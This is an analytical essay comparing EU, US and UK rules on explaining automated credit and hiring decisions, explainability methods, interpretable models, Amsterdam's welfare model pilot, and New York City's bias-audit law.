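The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, where most of the duties for high-risk systems are set out. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026.

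Probably few people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III started to apply, the Act binds its operators only if somebody significantly changes the design afterwards. Every system now in use will have been on the market before December 2027. The grace period also covers further copies of the same system, so a second lender could buy the unchanged model in 2028 and still benefit. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

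The wording better supports a private lender with an old model that argues it owes no explanation. But a court might decide that the list in Annex III is enough to identify the systems, and that a person's right to an explanation should not wait until the developers' duties apply.

Article 86 may not cover Anna's loan anyway, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. If so, Article 86 would be most useful to people such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a software ranking. She has no equivalent of the directive, and because a recruiter was involved, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply to her case.

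### The letters Anna would receive

In an EU country, the lender must tell Anna promptly that it has refused her loan and used automated processing. If she asks for an explanation, a helpful lender might write: "You scored 590 points and we lend from 600. You lost 45 points because your income is below €32,000 and our records show a missed payment in the past two years. Either a higher income or a clean record would have been enough." Anna would then know to look for her payment receipt. She could give her side and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

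A less helpful lender could write less because, as Górski points out, nobody has settled what the directive means by "logic", "significance" and "effects". The words could cover anything from a statement that the lender used a model to a set of formulas. Each member state also has to turn the directive into national law.

A letter under Article 86 would have to state the lender's decision and describe how the lender reached it. It might begin, "A model supplied by another company scored your application. A loan officer saw the score, but not your full file, and refused the loan." An auditor would find this description useful, but US law does not require the lender to provide it.

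In the US, Anna would not have to ask whether the lender had used a model. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving her completed application to notify her of the refusal, and must include the reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons could be as short as "income" and "payment history with us". According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Under the regulation, it is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender could still leave out the 590, the 600, and the fact that the two factors hurt her only in combination.

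In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it does not reflect the actual one. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the official commentary, which that withdrawal left in place.

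A British letter could be vaguer. Articles 22A to 22D require the lender to give Anna information about the decision but do not specify how much, although ministers can add detail through regulations. The core of the letter might read, "We refused your application automatically. You may comment, ask for a person to look at it, or contest the result." She could also use her right of access to request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 interpretation of those words, but it does not bind them.

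California law would probably not entitle Anna to an explanation of this loan decision. The state's regulations treat lending as a significant decision, but the privacy statute they implement exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That exemption covers most of what a consumer tells a lender in a loan application. If software had rejected her for a job instead, she could ask how it processed her information and how the employer used the output, though the employer could withhold trade secrets.

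### What legal experts thought of existing explanations

None of these laws prescribes a method for producing the explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal academics and practitioners who work on AI and law what they thought of existing methods. The researchers gave participants the case of a bank customer applying for credit and showed them explanations of the automated decision. Some were SHAP attributions, and others were contrastive explanations, which present a similar applicant who got a different result and so work much like counterfactuals.

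Nine experts completed a valid online questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six. They analysed the answers with grounded theory, building their categories from what the experts said instead of starting with a fixed list.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any method complied with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights. The CJEU adopted roughly the same test, and a list of SHAP values does not obviously pass it. Anna is unlikely to understand such a list if specialists in AI law struggle with it.

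The study included only nine hand-picked people, so it cannot show how common these opinions are. The researchers also assumed that Article 22 of the GDPR requires decisions to be understandable, so the study is not independent evidence that it does. They did not test the methods against the AI Act, which was still a draft when they designed the study.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

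In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) translated each of the Act's requirements for explanations into technical properties. The lawyer among them first read the Act's provisions and recitals, along with regulators' views, case law and scholarship, and noted who must receive an explanation, what it must explain, and when.

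For Article 86, they treated four properties as mandatory. An explanation should name every input that influenced the result, name no other inputs, be similar for similar applicants, and be short. They gave resistance to manipulation half weight, and decided that Article 86 does not require an explanation to cover the model's full rationale. The explanation must also concern a single decision and come after it, which disqualified one method that describes only average behaviour.

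Sovrano and colleagues then gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 for each property, based on the research literature. SHAP got 5 for both faithfulness properties, 4 for both robustness properties and 3 for brevity. Dividing by five and averaging within each group gives 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, and the mean of those is SHAP's score of 0.80. The same arithmetic gives the following results for the top five:

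| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that almost always gives the same result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules that imitates the model, built with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
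| CEM | The smallest sets of features whose presence or absence accounts for the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP also came first for the information that developers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

The order below first place depends heavily on individual marks. If Anchors had received 4 for brevity instead of 5, it would have dropped from second to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues tested their ranking by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order did not change. But they did not vary the marks, which are less certain than the weights. ChatGPT generated the first set of marks, and the authors changed all of them after reviewing the literature. Another team reading the same papers could easily differ by a point on some marks.

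SHAP's lead is more secure, but it too depends on a judgement others might dispute. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP values can vary widely among similar people if the model is complex, and cites research in which an adversary manipulated the values. If SHAP's marks for robustness were 2 instead of 4, it would score 0.67 and Anchors would narrowly lead.

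Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove legal compliance, and Anna's case shows why. The SHAP figures for her refusal identify every input that affected the result relative to the reference applicant, and no others, so they should get a perfect score for faithfulness. But they could mislead her about how much a clean payment record was worth.

### Describing a calculation and justifying a decision

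Górski doubts that a better explanation method would solve the problem. Drawing on the philosophy of science, he distinguishes between how somebody arrives at a decision and how they justify it. People who appeal a court judgment want the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not an account of which of the judge's neurons fired. He argues that explanation methods were designed for engineers and describe how a system reached its result. A firm that passes their output on to consumers may comply with the law on paper while giving consumers nothing they can act on, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

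The lender could describe Anna's result by stating that the combination of low income and a missed payment took 45 points off her score, but to justify the result it would have to explain why it was entitled to count that combination. The Consumer Credit Directive offers a standard for this, because it limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate to the credit. If she had missed a €40 payment eleven months ago, the lender would have to defend treating that as relevant to an €8,000 loan, and she could answer that it was disproportionate, an argument her SHAP values give her no basis to make.

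Existing guidance offers some support for this. The European data protection authorities recommend telling people why the categories of data used are pertinent, which goes beyond describing a calculation. Górski also cites his earlier studies, in which lawyers did not know what to do with explanations that highlighted passages of text, and tax lawyers found such output unlike anything they normally worked with. Those studies did not involve loan applicants, but applicants are unlikely to find SHAP values easier.

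The best reply is that a lender can write a respectable justification for almost any refusal, including a mistaken one. "Missed payments indicate a higher risk of default, and we have a duty to lend responsibly" is a sound reason, but it is useless to Anna if she never missed the payment. She needs a description of the calculation to know that she should look for the receipt. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because an appeal court can overturn a judgment if the written reasons do not support it, whereas a lender's letter may have no connection with what the model did. Górski himself suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with expert rules to guard against invention, but somebody would first have to establish why the model refused her.

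So a lender needs to supply the description before the justification, and an examiner should check that the two agree. The description can be more helpful than Górski fears. Günther and colleagues propose that explanation providers attach a card stating, in ordinary language, what the recipient may conclude from the explanation. Their sample card, based on old data, tells a refused applicant to increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if she opens a checking account, and that a new job could change the result.

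They also prove that a counterfactual reveals nothing reliable about how the model behaves unless it comes with a region, around either the applicant or the suggested change, in which the advice continues to hold. A complex model might approve Anna at an income of €32,000 and refuse her again at €33,000. Her lender's three-tree model cannot do this, so her card could say: "Any income of €32,000 or more would be enough, even if your debts rise or you change jobs, provided that we keep the same model and threshold."

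That describes a calculation, and Anna could plan around it. But Günther and colleagues have not yet tested their cards on users. She also could not learn from a card whether the lender may lawfully use an income cut-off that affects more women than men, so Górski's objection stands on that point.

### What an examiner would learn from the letters

The lender owes each of these explanations to one person. If half of its 40,000 applicants are women, and it approves 70% of the men and 61% of the women, it refuses 13,800 people. In the US, the lender should send all of them reasons or an offer of reasons, and it must keep its records of these for 25 months. In the EU, only people who ask would get a full explanation. If one in fifty asked, an examiner would find 276 letters, probably from people with more time and confidence than the other refused applicants.

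Even a complete set of refusal letters would leave out the 26,200 people the lender approved, so the examiner could not find the gap in approval rates from the letters alone. The examiner could count how often "income" appears in letters to women and to men, which might be a useful lead. But the letters would not show whether loan officers had waived the income cut-off for men with the same record as Anna, even if every detail in her own letter were accurate.

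The examiner would also learn little from the letters about how accurately the model predicts repayment, because they went to applicants the lender refused, who never got the chance to repay, and not to those who defaulted. None of the five rules clearly obliges the lender to tell Anna why it set the threshold at 600. The examiner would have to ask for the lender's internal records to find out who chose the figure and whether anyone had checked how it would affect the approval rate for women.

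## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

Anna's lender has to describe what its model did, and an examiner has to check that description against the model. Both jobs would take less work if the model were simple enough to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need such models, and that explaining a complex one afterwards is a poor substitute.

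She writes that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the firm could use it in place of the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false account, and Anna can't tell whether she is one of them.

An explanation can also predict the model's output well and still misstate how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

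Her argument is strongest against the kind of explanation she has in mind, a second model that imitates the first. A counterfactual explanation is much narrower, so a statement such as "With an income of €32,000 you would have received the loan" can be exactly true even of a model with hundreds of trees. But it can also leave out most of what matters, which is another of her complaints about explanations.

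### A scorecard that an auditor can check by hand

Rudin doesn't think one definition of an interpretable model can fit every field. For data in tables, she favours models with few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The scorecard that Anna's lender could have used instead of its trees is one such model. It starts at 520 points, adds 2 for each €1,000 of income and 10 for each year in the job, up to three years, and subtracts 30 for each missed payment. Anna scores 580, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 600.

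An auditor can recompute Anna's score by hand and see that she would have had 610 points without the missed payment. If that entry was the bank's mistake, she was denied the loan because of it. On the scorecard, a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 30 points at any income, whereas the same number in the letter based on Shapley values understated how much a clean record would have helped Anna.

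The auditor can also see how the card weighs one factor against another. A missed payment counts as much as €15,000 of income, and the lender should be able to justify this with repayment records. More income never lowers the score. An applicant with a clean record and three years in her job needs an income of €25,000, while one who has just started a job needs €40,000. That could disadvantage women who change jobs after having children, and the auditor can raise this before running any applications.

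Models with fewer inputs are also less prone to clerical errors. Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for the scorecard, which needs only three entries.

But the auditor can't tell from the card how large the gap between men and women will be, because that depends on who applies. The same card might produce almost no gap in a town where men and women change jobs equally often, but a wide one elsewhere. Somebody still has to check that the lender actually uses this card.

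### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must predict worse, an objection many developers would raise. She finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as income or missed payments. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on the same fixed set of data. Her team found mistakes in the data because they could read the results, and correcting those mistakes helped much more than changing the method.

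These examples come largely from her own field of work, and she allows that some applications might need a black box, though she hadn't met one. A useful check comes from three economists who disagree with her. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, used the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012, and predicted who would default within two years. The share of the variation in repayment that each model explained, on files it had not seen before, was roughly as follows:

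- boosted trees, a complex method, with all 518 variables: 28%
- an ordinary linear model with all 518 variables: 26%
- a commercial credit score used alone: 21%
- a linear model with five variables: 15%

Rudin's claim about methods fits these results well, since the trees barely beat the linear model. But nobody can read 518 weights, and cutting them to five lost almost half of the predictive power. The five-variable model was crude, though. A standard statistical procedure chose its variables, and when the economists used that procedure to find the five that best summarised repayment, two of the five recorded nearly the same thing about debt collection. The general pattern held with ten and twenty variables, but Blattner and colleagues didn't try a carefully designed scorecard, so we don't know how much accuracy a good one would lose on such data.

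### The economic case against a ban

Blattner and colleagues ask what a regulator should do if simple models do predict worse. In their setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as a smaller gap between groups. The regulator cannot take in the lender's whole model, either because it is too complex or because it is secret. It can learn only a handful of weights from a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.

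The regulator could ban complex models, which would limit the lender to a few variables and let the regulator see and dictate everything. Or the regulator could allow any model, provided that the few weights in the regression take the values it prescribes. The lender would then comply on those weights but could do as it liked in everything the regression doesn't capture.

Either policy costs the regulator something. Let *L* be the score the lender would ideally give an applicant, *R* the score the regulator would ideally give, and *s* and *t* two short lists of variables, with weights *a* and *b*. Averaging over all applicants (E), the regulator does better by allowing complex models if

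min E[(*L* − *R* − *a·s*)²] < min E[(*R* − *b·t*)²].

The left side is the part of the disagreement that a few weights cannot capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a few weights cannot capture. A ban therefore wastes value when the two parties' disagreement is easier to describe than a good model.

Suppose the regulator and Anna's lender disagree only about new jobs, which the regulator wants to count half as much. One variable fully describes their disagreement, so the left side is zero. The right side is larger because the regulator also wants the model to treat low income combined with a missed payment as a special risk, and a short weighted sum can't do that. In this case, the regulator should allow the trees and fix the weight on new jobs. If instead the lender profited from hundreds of small quirks in its model, and a scorecard predicted repayment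 nearly as well, the regulator should impose the ban. Rudin's argument about accuracy is, in effect, that the right side is usually small.

Banning models that people can't read can sometimes create a conflict between a vendor and its customer. For example, a vendor might build a medical test for the average patient, while a hospital cares about its own, older patients. If both want accurate predictions, a flexible model can satisfy them by being accurate for old and young patients alike, but a simple model has to compromise, and the vendor and the hospital will disagree about which patients it should fit best.

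Most explanation tools try to capture as much of a model's overall behaviour as possible, which can leave out the weights a regulator needs to see. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. Half of the applicants have a degree and fewer have gaps, so a one-variable summary would report the effect of the degree. But gaps may be related to gender, and a company that watches only the weight on degrees leaves the manager free to penalise gaps. The company should look at the gaps instead, although they explain less of the manager's scoring overall. In general, the regulator should pick the variables that best predict the disagreement. If it worries about a disparity between groups, those are the variables that best predict group membership.

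### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues then gave their regulator a preference for similar scores across ethnic groups. They estimated who belonged to a minority from names and addresses, and approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The July 2023 version of the paper gives these results:

| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
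|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five variables, lender's choice of weights | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice of weights | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with constraints on the variables that best summarise repayment | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with constraints on the variables that best predict minority status | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted constraint almost closed the gap, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. The constraint's variables included a person's average credit limit and whether they usually paid off their cards, while the general summary consisted mostly of past debt problems.

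The result is impressive, but it depends partly on the 85% cut-off. Measured by average scores instead of approvals, the gap was slightly smaller under the regulator's five-variable model (0.035) than under the targeted one (0.040). The loss of accuracy, which Blattner and colleagues call small, brought the complex model down to the level of the commercial credit score. Everyone in this test had already obtained a credit card, so the gap among all applicants might be different.

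In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The economists added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and repay in good times. The choice of variables hardly mattered here. The prediction error in bad times was 0.156 under both the targeted and the general constraint, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. It is less clear whether the lender gains from avoiding a ban. By the lender's own weighting of good and bad times, its average error would be 0.131 under the targeted constraint, 0.142 if the regulator dictated a simple model, and 0.123 if the lender could choose the simple model itself.

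This scheme works only if the regulator gets true weights from the model in use and knows in advance where its interests and the lender's diverge. A lender that calculates the weights itself has an obvious temptation to misreport them. Anna could read a scorecard and go to look for her receipt, but five regression weights agreed between the lender and its supervisor would not help her.

### When to set a rule and when to check it

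A ban on complex models restricts what a firm may build, and the regulator sets it before anyone has seen the data. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) compare such rules with setting conditions for the finished model before its launch and with penalising bad results afterwards. They also distinguish the stage a rule applies to from when someone checks compliance. For example, a regulator could require a model to be fair at launch but investigate it only if approval rates later turn out badly.

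In their worked example, a lender chooses between a risky model, which approves many people, and a conservative one. In a quarter of cases, the training data show that a downturn is certain, and only the lender prefers the risky model. In the rest, good times are twice as likely as bad, and both the lender and the regulator prefer the risky model. The regulator pays a cost *c* to check whether the lender's choice was reasonable given its data.

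| Policy | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky model | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2.5 | 2 |
| Check before every launch | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Check only if the risky model meets a downturn | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The ban doesn't help the regulator, because it also blocks the risky model when that is the right choice. The heavy penalty has the same effect, because it punishes bad luck as well as bad judgement, so the lender always avoids the risky model. Checking only after a downturn costs the least, because the threat of a check is enough to keep the lender honest and the regulator has to carry out the check in only a quarter of cases.

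Gillis and colleagues chose these payoffs as an illustration, so the table shows only that a ban can be wasteful. They also assume that a ban costs nothing to enforce, which is nearly true for scorecards. They think such rules can be useful when later checks are very expensive, for instance because the regulator can't easily get the training data, or when the dispute is only about which inputs a firm may use. A regulator with few statisticians might reasonably prefer scorecards for those reasons, even if they are somewhat less accurate. The cheap check after a downturn also requires the lender to have kept the data it used to choose its model.

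### Amsterdam's readable model

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested a readable model on welfare applicants. The system, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score, and those above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city described the reasons for each flag as transparent and explainable in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

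According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city used an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, much like a scorecard on which the points can rise and fall unevenly as an input increases. None of the inputs was gender or nationality. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also dropped age after an advisory council that included benefit recipients objected to it.

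To check for bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, meaning that investigators saw no reason for an investigation. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Another common measure, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, showed bias in the opposite direction, at 39.6% for Dutch nationals and 33.3% for the others. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

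The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among the remaining cases. The gap nearly vanished in the next test, so the city went ahead with the pilot and ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model.

This time the bias was reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. People found these differences, like the earlier bias, by comparing the results of investigations across groups, not by reading the model. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing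 individual files, so it designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. The journalists had to trust those figures, though they saw no sign of tampering.

The journalists report that in the pilot the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But according to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. It would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9 times in 100.

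Rudin argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. The Amsterdam case is only modest evidence for this. The advisory council's debate about the inputs had some effect, but the council could have had the same debate about a black box, given a list of its inputs. The curves could show how much each input added to a person's score, but not who would apply in the summer of 2023 or how often the model would be wrong about them.

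The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases.

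## The view that regulators should test decisions rather than ask for explanations

Amsterdam's officials could read every curve in their welfare model, but they found its bias by counting whom it had wrongly flagged. Some people conclude that regulators should test a model's decisions rather than ask for explanations. Many of the harms that discrimination law covers are in the outcomes for applicants, which anyone with the applications and results can measure without knowing how the model works. For example, a regulator can measure how much more often a lender refuses women than men, even if the lender's explanations are dishonest.

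Researchers tested people this way long before they tested software. Cen and Alur describe one such study in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper on access. Economists answered real job advertisements with invented CVs, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical CVs with African-American-sounding names. The economists didn't ask managers for their reasons, which a manager who discriminated would probably not have disclosed.

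Such tests work better on software than on people. A manager who knows about a test can behave better than usual while it lasts, and no company could have its whole hiring staff review thousands of made-up applications. A model can score them in minutes, and it treats them as it would real ones, provided that the lender has given the regulator access to the model it actually uses.

### What black-box access can establish

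Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. They consider what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the finished one. Auditors can establish how the system behaves only from the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce very different models. Anna's lender could show a regulator balanced repayment records and still use a model that disadvantages women.

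The paper concludes that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model. Such access exposes fewer trade secrets than the alternatives, and the regulator can run the same test before launch, after launch, and after the software firm has replaced its decision trees with a neural network. The earlier version of the paper called black-box access "often sufficient", but the later version puts more weight on what it misses, such as the developers' intentions.

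A regulator can't measure the gap between a lender's approval rates for men and women through queries alone. If it invents 1,000 applications, the gap it finds depends on the incomes it invents. It needs the applications that real people sent in, or at least a good description of them. Cen and Alur accept this, and think an auditor may need little else for a law about approval rates. But the lender holds those applications, so a regulator that doesn't want to rely on the lender's explanations still has to rely on its data.

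### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur turn a legal requirement into a test by writing it as a function *g* of the model *f*, where the model complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. If the law allowed approval rates to differ by at most five percentage points, *g* would be the difference minus five.

The best-known American benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a hiring guideline. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here *g* is 0.8 minus the ratio of the two rates. The rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

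Suppose a strict lender approves 30% of men and 21% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Anna's lender approves 70% of men and 61% of women. The gap is also nine points, but the ratio is 0.87, which passes. Someone therefore has to choose the measure, such as the gap or the ratio, before the test, and that choice can decide the result.

The number of applicants matters as well. The usual test divides the gap by the variation that chance would produce if the lender treated both groups alike:

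z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the overall rate (25.5%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio | z-score | How often chance alone would produce so large a gap |
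|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 14 times in 100 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 4.6 | 4 times in a million |

An auditor who receives only the ratio can't tell these cases apart. The smaller sample doesn't clear the lender either, because with 100 applicants in each group, the test would miss a real gap of this size about seven times in ten. The auditor would need roughly 370 applicants in each group to catch it eight times in ten.

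The burden of proof determines who benefits from a small sample. If it falls on the regulator, the lender has every reason to hand over as few records as it can. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York's law on hiring tools, which requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't say what the auditor should presume. A test can produce significant evidence only against a presumption. So if the law presumes that a tool is fair, and the tool is fair, no amount of data will make the audit significant.

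The law could instead presume a violation and make the lender prove that its ratio is at least 0.8. A lender that approved 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would then fail, because a lender with a true ratio of exactly 0.8 would get a result that good about 15 times in 100. With 260 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, it would have just enough evidence to prove its case. The main attraction of reversing the burden is that lenders would want to supply more records. But a small lender, however fair, might never have enough applicants to clear itself.

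### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, comes closest to a full-scale trial of regulating by outcomes. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Dividing each share by the highest group's share gives the "impact ratio". The auditor does this for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 without breaking it. The median is also a poor guide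 for an employer that interviews only the top 5%, since two groups can have the same share above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool falls outside that definition if the employer weighs its score no more heavily than other criteria and doesn't use it to overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't check.

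For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This sounds worse than it is, because one audit can contain about twenty comparisons, some of them between small groups. If a fair tool went through twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

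The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Employers or their software vendors supply them, and the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 20% of 200 women and 40% of 200 men for office jobs, and 60% of 200 women and 40% of 200 men for warehouse jobs. The ratio is 0.50 for office jobs, where women are selected less often, and 0.67 for warehouse jobs, where men are. When the data are pooled, the ratio is 1.00, because the tool selected 160 of 400 people in each group. A Stanford study found that tools can pass their bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

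Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Another 16% of reports used "test data", which the law allows when real data are too scarce. Some auditors had generated the candidates' scores at random, so their audits provided no information about the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells software for these audits, also name data reliability as a difficulty in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

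Supporters of testing can fairly reply that New York hasn't tried what they propose, because the law doesn't guarantee the auditor black-box access and most audits are calculations on past results that the firms provided. Access to the tool would address the complaint about random scores, since the auditor could generate real ones, but it wouldn't help with pooling or with deciding which tools the law covers.

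### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Its page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that haven't complied. But a candidate who never received a notice probably doesn't know that a tool scored her, so employers that violate the law most seriously may be the least likely to be reported.

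In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits without needing access to a model. The department hadn't consulted the city's own technology office.

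The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including one to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. This would bring it closer to testing decisions itself. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, reports that he has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

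It is too early to say whether this has changed what employers do. In August, an overview by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still discussed the law under the heading "Enforcement Gaps". New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Missing traits and chosen samples

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some candidates was missing. To estimate how much this could matter, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either all or none of them. If *s* of the group's *a* known members were selected and *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

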